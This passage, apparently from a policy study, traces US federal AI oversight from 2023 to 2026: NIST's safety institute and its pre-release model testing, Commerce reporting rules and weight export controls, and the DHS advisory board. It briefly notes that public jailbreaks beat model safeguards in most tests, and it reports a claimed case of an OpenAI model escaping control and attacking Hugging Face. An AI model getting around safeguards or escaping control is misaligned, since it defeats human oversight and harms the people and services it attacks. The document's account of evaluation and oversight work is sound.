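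In December 2023, members of the House Science Committee from both parties wrote to NIST about planned research grants connected with the institute, particularly a possible grant to RAND, a think tank with financial links to effective altruist donors. They complained of a lack of transparency and asked why NIST had announced no competition for the grants. According to the news report *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*, the lawmakers expected NIST to hold AI safety researchers to the same standards of scientific quality as other recipients of federal money. A NIST spokesperson replied that the agency was exploring options for a competitive process. The committee does not seem to have wanted the institute closed, since its senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, signed the House request for the institute's first $10 million two months after the letter.

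### Agreements with developers

Raimondo published the institute's strategic vision in May 2024, at the opening of an AI summit in Seoul. Its three goals were to advance the science of AI safety, develop and spread good safety practices, and support the institutions and communities working on the subject. These goals describe kinds of work, so they left room for both frontier risk and narrower harms. The Commerce Department's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* also announced plans for a global network of safety institutes and noted that the US institute had recently established a presence in the San Francisco area, where several leading developers are based.

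In August 2024 the institute signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. Each company agreed to give the institute access to major new models before and after their public release, and to work with it on research into how to evaluate and reduce risks. Compliance was voluntary, so a company that withheld a model would have lost some standing with the government but would not have broken any law.

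These agreements are better evidence of a claim than the institute's launch is. Biden did not tell the institute to test companies' unreleased models until the 2024 memorandum. By then it had tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the company released two days before Biden signed the memorandum. The institute's leaders had acted before the published order, but Raimondo's promise in November 2023 to evaluate frontier models shows that they had political backing for this testing from the start.

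### How the first tests worked

The institute worked with its British counterpart to test two models before release, the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, which came out on 5 December 2024. They ran separate tests and discussed the results. They tested Claude in four domains: biology, cyberattacks, software and AI development, and safeguards, which are the measures meant to stop a model from answering harmful requests. They left safeguards out of the o1 tests.

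NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* describes four test methods. The testers asked the model questions with known answers, and another model usually graded its responses. They also gave it practical tasks to carry out as an agent, had scientists watch it work and ask further questions, and had machine-learning experts try to get around its safeguards.

US AISI and UK AISI (2024) describe the loop used for the agent tasks in their technical report on Claude. The testers' software sent the model a description of the task, a list of available tools and a record of every step so far. The model replied with its reasoning and a proposed action, such as a command to run. The software ran the command on an isolated virtual computer, added the result to the record and sent everything back to the model. The loop continued until the model finished or ran out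 of steps.

Staff first tried each set of tasks on a small sample, looked for faults in the setup that might make the model seem weaker than it was, and corrected them before the full run. On tasks where a user could easily check the answer, they allowed several attempts and counted the task as solved if any attempt succeeded, since a real attacker could also keep trying.

The main published scores, with the best of the older models tested alongside each one, were:

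| Test | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: 40 public cyber challenges | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| UK: cyber tasks at apprentice level | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| US: improving machine-learning models | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| UK: software engineering | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| UK: general reasoning | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

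On the machine-learning test, 0% meant no improvement and 100% meant the best improvement that humans had achieved. The other figures are success rates.

Many of these differences are too small to mean much. On the American cyber test, Claude solved 13 challenges and the best comparison model solved 14. The testers measured uncertainty by the standard error, which is the spread of the scores across tasks divided by the square root of the number of tasks. For 13 successes in 40, the standard error is about seven percentage points, so a gap of one challenge, or 2.5 points, is not evidence of a real difference. The result for o1 is firmer because, according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, o1 solved every challenge that any comparison model solved, plus three in cryptography that none of them did.

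Scores from the two exercises should not be compared. The comparison models for o1 included the upgraded Claude and all the other models from the first exercise. Their best score for improving machine-learning models was 49%, although Claude had scored 57% a few weeks earlier, and their best score on the British cyber tasks rose from 36% to 46%. Because the models were the same, the setup or chance must account for much of the change. The version of o1 under test also often made mistakes when using tools, so the testers had to build in ways for it to recover.

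In biology, the American testers used multiple-choice questions about practical research, and Claude did significantly worse than human experts on most of them. When the testers gave it bioinformatics software, however, it did better than the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences. Testing a model alone can therefore understate what a user with ordinary laboratory software could do. In the safeguard tests, publicly known jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to get round a model's refusals, worked in most cases.

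Neither exercise directly tested whether a model would deceive its operators or resist control. The tests of AI development come closest, since a model that can improve other models might speed up AI research in ways that people find hard to supervise, but they measure only what a model is able to do.

US AISI and UK AISI also warned readers not to take the results as a sign that a model was safe to release. They had limited time with each model and spent much less on each task than a human expert would have cost. They gave their findings to the developers before release, and the developers could choose whether to take them into account. The institutes published their findings on Claude four weeks after its launch and those on o1 thirteen days after.

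### The TRAINS taskforce and two failed bills

In November 2024, four weeks after Biden signed the memorandum, the institute set up and chaired the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce. The other members came from the Defense Department, including the NSA; the Energy Department and its national laboratories; the Department of Homeland Security, including its cybersecurity agency; and the National Institutes of Health. The members were to develop tests together and assess the risks of advanced models in fields such as nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and critical infrastructure.

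The institute's main weakness was that, as a small unit in a measurement laboratory, it had few people who knew about weapons or professional hacking. The taskforce offered a way around this. Some cooperation was visible within weeks, when NIST credited specialists from other agencies in its account of the o1 evaluation. Specialists from the NSA and Homeland Security's cybersecurity agency had helped with the cyber tests, and specialists from the National Institutes of Health and Homeland Security had helped with biology. NIST did not say there how many specialists took part or whether they came through TRAINS. The security agencies lent expertise to a civilian unit and let it keep the lead, which suggests they did not want the work for themselves. But this is weak evidence of their preferences, because Biden had just told them to cooperate.

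In 2024, members of Congress tried to pass a law that would define the institute's duties and make it harder to abolish. The Senate Commerce Committee approved the Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act. In the House, the Science Committee approved the AI Advancement and Reliability Act, sponsored by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Ted Lieu. The House bill already dropped "safety" from the proposed name, the Center for AI Advancement and Reliability. *Opening Statement of Chairman Frank Lucas at Full Committee Markup* explains that the center would study the robustness, resilience and safety of AI.

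A Republican committee spokesperson told FedScoop that the House bill was more stripped down than the Senate's, since it would authorise only a centre and a consortium. Neither bill became law before that Congress ended in January 2025. The institute had supporters in both parties and both chambers, but when the Trump administration began, it had no legal existence separate from NIST, so a Commerce Secretary could reorganise it by announcement.

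### From AISI to CAISI

Kelly stepped down shortly after Trump's inauguration and later joined Anthropic. In March 2025, Wired reported that NIST had revised its agreement for members of the institute's consortium. The new version left out references to AI safety, responsible AI and fairness, and asked members to prioritize reducing ideological bias. This changed the terms of cooperation for outside researchers but did not by itself alter what the institute's staff tested.

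On 23 May 2025, the Republican chairman and senior Democrat of the House committee on competition with China asked the new Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, to expand the AI Safety Institute. They argued that the United States needed to understand and predict China's progress in AI better (House Select Committee on the CCP, *House China Committee Urges Commerce Department to Expand AI Safety Institute’s Role*, 2025). Lutnick announced the institute's new name eleven days later.

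The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), dated 3 June, presents the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) as a break with the past. Lutnick said that censorship and regulation had operated "under the guise of national security" and that these standards would no longer limit innovators. This complaint does not describe the institute well, because the institute's tests were voluntary and its guidelines were not binding. A week later, slides that NIST (2025) prepared for its advisory committee confirmed that CAISI would stay inside NIST.

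Lutnick's list of tasks shows more continuity than the speech. The earlier tasks below come from the launch announcement, the 2024 memorandum and the TRAINS taskforce:

| Subject | AISI, 2023 to 2024 | CAISI, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Contact with companies | Government's primary contact for developers | Industry's primary contact in government |
| Testing | Voluntary and unclassified, before release | Voluntary and unclassified |
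| Cyber, biological and chemical risks | Included | Included, as examples of "demonstrable risks" |
| Models acting autonomously | Included | Absent |
| Guidelines | Safety, security and testing | Security, plus help with voluntary standards |
| AI-generated content | Standards for authenticating it | Absent |
| Foreign AI | No specific task | Compare American and adversary systems; look for backdoors and foreign influence |
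| Other agencies | Chair TRAINS and receive test results | Coordinate with Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, intelligence agencies and the White House science office |
| Work abroad | Align with allied institutes | Oppose burdensome foreign regulation; seek American dominance of AI standards |

CAISI would still do the core of the job, persuading companies to hand over models and testing whether they could help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons. Its work abroad changed most, from cooperating on safety to defending American industry. The international network of safety institutes that Raimondo had planned also continued, under a name that emphasised measurement and evaluation.

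The phrase "demonstrable risks" seems intended to exclude more speculative dangers, the most prominent of which in 2025 was loss of control. But Lutnick introduced his three risks with "such as", so the list was not exhaustive. The 2024 memorandum, which covered autonomous models, also remained in force until June 2026, so for a year it applied to CAISI alongside Lutnick's instruction, which did not mention them. In the meantime, CAISI's work on AI agents included a request for public comment on how to deploy them securely. This work overlaps only partly with loss of control, because much of the security problem with agents is misuse by outsiders who feed an agent hostile instructions.

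In 2025, CAISI carried out its new tasks in an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. It compared several of them with American models and reported that the DeepSeek models performed worse, were easier to turn against their users and repeated more of the Chinese government's positions. NIST lists a second evaluation, of DeepSeek V4 Pro, in April 2026. Because DeepSeek makes its models' weights public, CAISI could test them without an agreement with the company, but only after release. Such a comparison helps American developers commercially as well as warning users about security. NIST's list also includes reports closer to its traditional work, such as one on the statistical validity of model evaluations. The scientists who worried about NIST's methods in 2024 would probably have recognised these reports as their kind of work.

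### New agreements and a vacant post

In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow the government to evaluate models before and after release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. A spokesperson said the 2024 partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI were continuing under renegotiated terms that reflected Lutnick's directives and the AI Action Plan. Five of the leading American developers now had agreements with CAISI, which Trump's officials had once been expected to redirect towards speeding up AI.

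CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased, according to *Trump's AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did* (Goldman, 2026). Its staff were still doing recognisably the same work, so the institute had survived the change of President. Carpenter would expect this of a unit with rare skills and supporters in both parties. But the officials who want politicians to get the credit also have a case, since the Action Plan directed CAISI to evaluate frontier models, and alarm about the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had made testing politically attractive by the time of the new agreements.

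CAISI's leadership was much less stable than its work. In April 2026 the Commerce Department appointed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, and removed him after four days. Unnamed officials told reporters that nobody had informed them of the appointment. The administration was then in a dispute with Anthropic, which it had labelled a national security threat after the company refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology. At the end of the month the department chose Chris Fall, an Energy Department official in Trump's first term, who resigned in July. According to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026), a department official said Fall's appointment had been interim from the outset. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head. Commerce officials expected to name a permanent head within weeks but had not done so by November.

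That autumn the institute, then called CAISI, took its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The change followed Trump's order that the executive branch use "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", as Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* reported. The renaming came with no published list of new tasks like the one Lutnick issued in 2025.

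A change in who supervised the staff mattered more. On 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by the news site The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A senior Commerce official said that Lutnick had invited both men six months earlier to help manage the unit, which would have been around the time of Burns's dismissal. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

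*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News on 8 November, gives a somewhat different account. Two former officials said that the administration had recently asked CAISSI officials to report informally to a White House office. Both stories rely largely on unnamed sources, and CAISSI formally remained part of the Commerce Department, but both describe control moving towards the President's staff.

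Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute the centre's findings in deference to the technology industry. The risk is greater because the centre had stopped publishing its reports on models. Others thought that closeness to the President could bring the unit more prominence and perhaps more money. The unit could therefore gain funds and lose control over its own conclusions at the same time. This is awkward for theories of autonomy, because it would be a bad outcome by Wilson's standard but would satisfy a budget maximiser.

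The institute continued some technical work with outside help. In October 2026 Scale AI, which builds tests and training data for AI, published DualChem, a benchmark of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale had developed it with the institute under an agreement announced in February 2025. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that Scale ran it on roughly 30 frontier models, which answered about half the questions correctly on average. The models usually answered even when they identified possible harmful uses of a question.

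Max Fenkell, a Scale executive, said that the government had chosen chemistry as the subject and that the company could easily build similar tests in any other field. This division of labour, with officials choosing the questions and a contractor doing the laborious part, fits Dunleavy's account. It also weakens the argument that only the institute can do its work. However, a company could not easily replace the government's knowledge of which dangers matter, or developers' willingness to give the government unreleased models.

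### A third attempt at a statute

The institute's budget did not grow with its duties. In January 2026 Congress provided $55 million for NIST's AI research and measurement, and up to $10 million specifically for CAISI. In November the Associated Press also put the centre's allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of what its British counterpart receives, though Britain has far fewer frontier developers to test. Kratsios told a House hearing in July that CAISI could benefit from more resources, partly because testing specialists can earn much more in private companies.

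Obernolte returned to the question of a statute on 18 June, when he introduced the AI Security and Innovation Act with co-sponsors from both parties. The House Science Committee approved it a week later by 29 votes to 0. The bill would put the centre into law as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. It would also authorise $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). An authorisation only sets the amount Congress may later provide, so the centre would still depend on annual spending bills.

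Obernolte himself called $20 million insufficient for the responsibilities in the bill. He offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it, saying nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also favoured a higher figure but did not want to endanger the bill's progress. Obernolte withdrew a second amendment, which would have lifted a cap on the number of technical experts the centre could hire.

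The committee widened the centre's proposed work. Members added research on interpretability, standards for AI agents, and a duty to assess trends in autonomous AI research and development, in which AI systems do AI research themselves. That duty would restore part of what the June 2025 list left out. At the July hearing, Obernolte argued that CAISI's mission was urgent, citing as proof OpenAI's disclosure that week that one of its models had escaped control and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. CAISI's published instructions did not mention loss of control.

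By early December 2026, three years after Raimondo's announcement, the bill had not become law and the centre still had no statute or permanent director. In November, 26 House members, seven of them Republicans, had formed a caucus to promote bipartisan legislation on AI safety (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*).

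## The Commerce Department's attempt to require reports from AI developers

NIST has to ask companies for access to their models, but another Commerce Department agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), can demand information from them. BIS decides which American goods and technologies need an export licence, and it also conducts mandatory surveys of industries that the armed forces depend on. In 2024 BIS used its survey powers to question AI developers, and then proposed to make them report every quarter.

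### The power to demand information

The survey powers come from the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 to secure military supplies during the Korean War. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes the three parts still in use. Title I lets the President make companies accept government contracts and put them ahead of other work. Title III authorizes loans, purchases and subsidies to expand production. Title VII contains general provisions, including a power to collect information. Anyone who refuses to provide that information can be fined up to $10,000.

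The reporting duty in the 2023 executive order relied only on Title VII of the Defense Production Act. Title VII's information clause lets the President require reports, inspect records and premises, and take sworn testimony where this is "necessary or appropriate" to enforce or administer the Act. It also expressly covers studies of whether American industry can support the national defence. President Obama delegated this power to the Commerce Department in 2012, and the department delegated it to its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS uses it to survey companies, normally at the request of other agencies such as the Defense Department or NASA. Most of the surveys cover employment, supply chains, finances, production and research.

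On 26 January 2024, two days before Biden's deadline, BIS sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning dual-use foundation models. The tech lobby, Republican lawmakers and conservative activists were by then campaigning against the use of emergency powers for this purpose, according to AllSides' *Conservatives prepare attack on Biden's AI order* (2024). The government still compelled frontier developers to report at least once. The Act bars BIS from publishing confidential answers unless the President finds that secrecy would harm national defence, and the public does not know what the companies said.

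### The proposed rule

BIS published its proposal for regular reports in the Federal Register (2024) on 11 September. It would have applied to American citizens, permanent residents and organisations, including companies' foreign branches, and to anyone located in the United States. They would have had to report if they passed either of the order's computing thresholds, by carrying out a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations or by acquiring or building a computing cluster with a theoretical maximum above 10²⁰ operations per second and network links faster than 300 gigabits per second. BIS planned a separate survey for models trained mainly on biological sequences, for which the threshold was lower.

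At full theoretical speed, a cluster at the threshold would reach 10²⁶ operations in 10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds, or about 11.6 days. At an average of 40 per cent of that speed, the run would take about 29 days. A company could therefore start and finish training a reportable model between quarterly reports, which is presumably why BIS wanted companies to report planned runs as well as completed ones. A cluster a tenth of the size would need at least 116 days. Its owner would not have to report the cluster, but a developer who used it to reach 10²⁶ operations would still have to report the model.

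AI chips spend most of their time multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a third. BIS specified that each combined multiplication and addition counts as two operations, so a developer who counted it as one would believe that a model at the threshold was only halfway to it.

Companies would have emailed notifications to BIS on 15 April, 15 July, 15 October and 15 January, listing any reportable activities they planned for the following six months. BIS would have replied with questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer them, 14 days to complete an unfinished answer and seven days to clarify one. A company that stopped its reportable activities would have had to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop notifying BIS.

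The questions had to cover four subjects:

- current and planned training, including protection of the training process against sophisticated attackers
- who owns and holds the model's weights, and how they protect them from theft
- the results of relevant red-team tests, and what the company had done to make the model safer
- anything else about safety, reliability or national security risks

The rule would have required developers to file reports but not to run tests. A developer that had never checked whether its model could help someone make a pathogen would have had no result to report. BIS also could not have used the rule to delay a release or order a change to a model.

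The proposal kept the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model, so it covered both misuse and loss of control. But METR's *Response to proposed rule by the Bureau of Industry and Security* (2024) pointed out that the specific hazards, such as biological weapons, software exploits and self-replication, appeared only in the introduction and not in the text that would become law. METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, wanted BIS to add them to that text. It also pointed out an error in the wording about measures to "improve performance" on red-team tests, because a better score on a test of whether a model can help with a biological weapon means the model is more dangerous.

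The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was carrying out an assignment but chose some details itself, including the quarterly timetable. In the bureau's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), BIS head Alan Estevez presented the reports as an extension of its long history of industry surveys. The proposal estimated how many hours companies would spend on the reports, but not how many BIS would spend.

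### What the commenters wanted

The main business groups did not ask BIS to drop the rule. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) wanted annual reports instead of quarterly ones. *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2024) asked for reports once or twice a year and 60 days to answer questions. The software industry's association, SIIA (2024), accepted that BIS had relevant expertise but was concerned about the quarterly timetable. These comments were milder than the lobbying of January 2024, perhaps because the groups thought they had little chance of defeating a rule the President had ordered.

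Much of their complaint was about BIS's estimate of the work involved. BIS expected the rule to apply to at most 15 companies and to take them a total of 5,000 hours a year. For 15 companies, that is an average of 333 hours each, or about eight weeks of one person's time. This is the lowest possible average, though the Chamber called it the maximum that BIS expected. With fewer companies the average would be higher, reaching 1,000 hours with five. The Chamber was still probably right that the work was larger than BIS suggested, because each report would need contributions from engineers, testers, business planners and lawyers. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024), which supported quarterly reports, argued that the cost was minimal compared with that of building a large model or running a cluster.

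Supporters and critics agreed that email was a poor way to send such sensitive information. A file showing where a company keeps its model weights and how it guards them would be useful to anyone trying to steal them. METR suggested end-to-end encryption, the Center for AI Policy wanted an encrypted file-sharing platform, and CCIA asked for stronger safeguards and an explicit exemption from freedom of information requests.

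Commenters disagreed more about the thresholds. The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Rule* (2024) called computing power a poor measure of risk, since an efficient smaller model might be more dangerous than a larger one. It noted that the AI Safety Institute, in the same department, recommended judging models by their abilities, and asked BIS to do the same. The criticism is fair for finished models, but a threshold based on performance would not have given BIS advance warning of planned ones. The Center for AI Policy accepted computing power as an interim threshold for BIS to revise over time.

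Several AI safety groups thought the rule was too narrow. MIRI's *Response to BIS AI Reporting Requirements RFC* (2024) proposed extra reports whenever something significant and unexpected happened. The Future of Life Institute's *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements* and IAPS's *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* both recommended a channel for companies' employees to report directly to the government. That would have given BIS a check on what the companies chose to disclose.

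### Was the Act stretched?

Other opponents rejected the legal basis altogether. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), a conservative advocacy group, urged BIS to withdraw the rule, calling it a misuse of emergency powers that would lead to indefinite reporting. The Washington Times (2024) reported that Neil Chilson, a witness at a House hearing in March 2024, had argued that the order would let the government watch an entire industry for risks unrelated to production. Twenty states led by the Utah Attorney General objected in a letter to Raimondo about the order that the Act lets a president order military materials but not supervise a new technology.

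*Executive Orders on AI* (Mehra, 2025) set out the argument in most detail. The information clause is broad, but it is tied to administering the Act, which is meant to ensure that goods and services for national defence are available. Past presidents used the Act for tangible things such as minerals, pipelines and vaccines, and AI was not in short supply. Mehra also thought the order might fall under the major questions doctrine, under which courts hesitate to find powers of great economic or political significance in unclear laws. Courts have usually applied that doctrine to agency regulations, so it would have applied more naturally to a final BIS rule than to the order.

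BIS argued in its proposal that makers of aircraft, sensors and security software already used AI, so the government needed to know which companies could supply advanced models. BIS said the government also needed test results to judge whether those models were reliable enough for weapons, security details to judge whether an enemy could tamper with them, and information about dangerous abilities to prepare for adversaries using them.

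Mehra's brief deals mainly with the order and emphasizes its general aims, such as preventing discrimination and labelling AI-generated content. The four subjects in the proposed rule included neither. Mehra also accepted that a president could probably require companies to disclose security weaknesses to protect against foreign adversaries, which is close to part of what BIS proposed.

The January 2024 survey seems easier to defend than permanent quarterly reporting on safety tests, because the Act expressly allows studies of industry. The quarterly reporting was less like the surveys BIS normally conducts. BIS never had to defend a final rule in court, so whether the Act allowed such reporting remained unresolved.

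### What happened to the reports

Before BIS had finished the rule, Trump revoked the 2023 executive order that contained the instruction to collect the reports. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) lists the rule only as a proposal. BIS does not appear to have published a final version or a formal withdrawal.

The underlying power was less secure than one granted by an ordinary law, because most of the Act expires unless Congress renews it. It lapsed in October and November 2025 and was next due to expire on 30 September 2026. In April 2026 a House committee voted 41 to 0 for a bill that would extend it to 2031 and raise the maximum fine for withholding information to $100,000. The administration was still turning to the Act that October, this time to increase fuel production, according to CBS News' *Trump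 to use the Defense Production Act*.

Despite Republican objections to Biden's reporting requirement, the next administration threatened to use the Defense Production Act against an AI company. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth warned Anthropic that he might use the Act to obtain the company's technology on the Pentagon's terms. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, judged that Hegseth probably meant Title I, a far more coercive power than the one behind the reporting requirement.

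### The export control on model weights

BIS also tried to control exports of frontier models. On 13 January 2025, a week before Biden left office, it announced the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. Thompson Hine's *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing ICs* (2025) describes the framework as an attempt to balance national security with innovation and the responsible spread of technology. Most of it concerned advanced chips, which would need a licence for export anywhere in the world, with exceptions for destinations that raised no security concerns. It also added a control on the weights of what the Federal Register called "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models".

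Weights are an obvious thing to control because someone who copies them can run the model without its developer's permission and can try to remove its safeguards. The control covered only "closed-weight" models, meaning those whose weights the developer has not published. A licence would do little to protect weights that anyone can already download. Oddly, though, this limit meant that a developer could still publish a model's weights, while a private transfer of the same weights to a foreign data centre might need a licence.

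The licence requirement gave BIS more power than the reporting rule, because it let the bureau refuse licences rather than only read reports. It was also closer to the bureau's core mission. Section 4 of the 2023 executive order had not asked for such a control, so it is more plausibly BIS's own claim to authority than the reporting rule was. But the White House probably agreed to it, given its large effects on trade and diplomacy.

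The framework took effect immediately, but BIS gave exporters 120 days from publication before they had to comply with most of it. On 13 May 2025, two days before that period ended, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the framework, objecting that it would have stifled innovation and damaged diplomatic relations. BIS told its enforcement staff not to apply the framework and promised a formal notice of rescission and a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* notes that the framework would have imposed the first export controls on model weights, but these controls never became binding in practice.

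BIS returned its focus to hardware. Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) lists the documents BIS issued on the day it announced the rescission: a policy statement on chips used to train AI models, advice to companies on preventing the diversion of chips, and guidance on Chinese chips. These controls affect who can build a frontier model abroad, but they give the government little information about what American models can do.

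The Commerce Department tried both mandatory reports and voluntary testing with American developers, and only the testing survived. The reporting requirement may have failed because companies and Republicans disliked compulsion, but it also depended, unlike the testing institute, on an executive order that Trump revoked. Halperin's theory explains why BIS kept its work on chips, but not why it lost the control on model weights, which used its ordinary licensing methods. The theory that politicians decide explains both.

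Testers can discover an ability that the developer missed, while the required reports would have shown where companies were building clusters, what they planned to train and how well they guarded their model weights. Every company above the thresholds would have had to report, even without an agreement with the institute. Trump's 2026 executive order revived part of the aim by seeking what Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) calls early visibility into frontier capabilities, but the order's framework for access to unreleased models is voluntary.

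## The Department of Homeland Security and its AI Safety and Security Board

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) invited the chief executives of AI developers onto an advisory board while the Commerce Department was trying to make those developers file reports. DHS's cybersecurity agency wrote advice for the companies that run power grids and pipelines, and its office for weapons of mass destruction studied how AI might help someone build such weapons. None of this work gave DHS power over AI developers. The weapons study dealt directly with frontier risk, while most of the other work concerned narrower harms.

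### The department's stake

DHS has long had three responsibilities that bear on AI. It coordinates the protection of critical infrastructure in sixteen sectors, including energy, transport, finance and agriculture. It defends the computer networks of civilian federal agencies. It tries to prevent and detect attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which Congress created in 2018, handles most of the infrastructure and network protection. A separate Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office handled the weapons work until 2026.

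The department was working on AI before Biden signed the 2023 executive order. In April 2023 Secretary Alejandro Mayorkas set up an AI task force and named Eric Hysen the department's first chief AI officer, according to the press release reproduced in SecurityInfoWatch's *New DHS Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board tags public/private sectors* (2024). This was a claim by the test of dates, but it concerned the department's own use of AI. The task force was to help staff screen cargo, spot goods made with forced labour and find fentanyl shipments. A 2024 drive to recruit 50 AI experts, which drew more than 4,000 applications, had similar aims.

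The department had also warned in its annual threat assessment in September 2023 that AI could make cyberattacks on pipelines and railways larger, faster and harder to detect. It proposed no testing of the models that might be used in such attacks. The President assigned nearly all of the department's later work on frontier models.

### The board

Secretary Mayorkas announced the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board on 26 April 2024. The 2023 executive order had told him to create it and had limited its advice to AI in critical infrastructure. DHS's *Establishment of the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board* (2024) also cites as authority section 871(a) of the Homeland Security Act, which lets the Secretary set up advisory committees and exempt them from the Federal Advisory Committee Act. Mayorkas exempted the board from that act, which normally requires open meetings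 and public records, because of the sensitivity of the board's subject.

The board's duties were "solely advisory in nature". The Secretary appointed up to 35 members for two-year terms, could dismiss them at any time, and chaired the board without a vote. Its main purpose was to advise on the security of infrastructure "in its use of artificial intelligence", so it was concerned mainly with matters such as a utility's choice of software, and only marginally with the abilities of unreleased models.

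Mayorkas chose 22 members and told reporters he had been personally involved in the selection. Thirteen ran large companies, ten of them in technology: OpenAI, Anthropic, Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, AMD, IBM, Cisco and Adobe. The other three ran Delta Air Lines, Occidental Petroleum and the arms manufacturer Northrop Grumman. Three members were public officials: the governor of Maryland, the mayor of Seattle and the White House science adviser. The remaining six came from civil rights groups, research and other nonprofit organisations.

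Thirteen members gave statements for the announcement. Most wrote in general terms about responsible AI or their own industries. Only Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, mentioned testing the safety of frontier systems.

From the start, Mayorkas said the board would produce guidelines and best practices and was "not a board focused on theory", as The Stack quoted him. He gave few details of what the department itself was doing to defend infrastructure against AI, according to The Record's *DHS announces AI safety board with OpenAI founder*. When a reporter asked about robocalls that had imitated Biden's voice before the New Hampshire primary, a serious but narrower harm than an attack on infrastructure, he replied that such incidents were why the board existed.

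The board first met in early May 2024. Mayorkas told reporters at a security conference that week that members had discussed infrastructure security and the civil rights implications of the department's own use of AI, and that several had warned that AI could perpetuate bias. According to The Record's *Mayorkas*, they also began planning defences against malicious uses and unintended consequences of AI. GovCIO Media's *DHS AI Board Sees Civil Rights as ‘Part and Parcel’* reports that Mayorkas said members saw civil rights as part of safety, and that he hoped the board could help align AI rules between countries. The department planned quarterly meetings, which would have allowed about three before the change of administration.

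### Objections to the membership

Critics objected that the department was asking companies for advice on a product they sold. Timnit Gebru, a former Google researcher and well-known critic of large technology companies, said "foxes guarding the hen house is an understatement". The Stack doubted that companies with billions invested in AI would recommend substantial limits on its use, particularly when infrastructure operators had so much money to spend on it.

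Most of the developers on the board kept their model weights private. In ITPro's *Concerns raised over lack of open source representation*, Joseph Thacker, an AI engineer at the security company AppOmni, worried that these developers had a commercial incentive to advise against open models "for 'safety reasons'". Meta, then the most prominent American developer of open models, had no seat. Thacker still expected the board to help developers and infrastructure companies exchange information.

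Mayorkas answered that it was very important to include the developers of such a powerful tool, given their experience and their influence over how AI develops. FedScoop's *DHS launches safety and security board focused on AI and critical infrastructure* reports that he told reporters he had "no hesitation" about choosing OpenAI's Sam Altman. He said he had left out social media companies because their business was separate from the board's main concern, which explains Meta's absence only if Meta is treated purely as a social network.

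His reply is reasonable about expertise, because in 2024 the leading developers knew more than anyone in government about what their models could do, but it does not address the conflict of interest. A department can learn what developers know by questioning them, as BIS did in its survey, without giving them seats on the body that drafts its recommendations. The exemption from open meetings made the problem worse, because outsiders could not see which members had argued for or against a recommendation. Mayorkas could reject anything the board proposed, which limited the harm.

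### Advice for infrastructure

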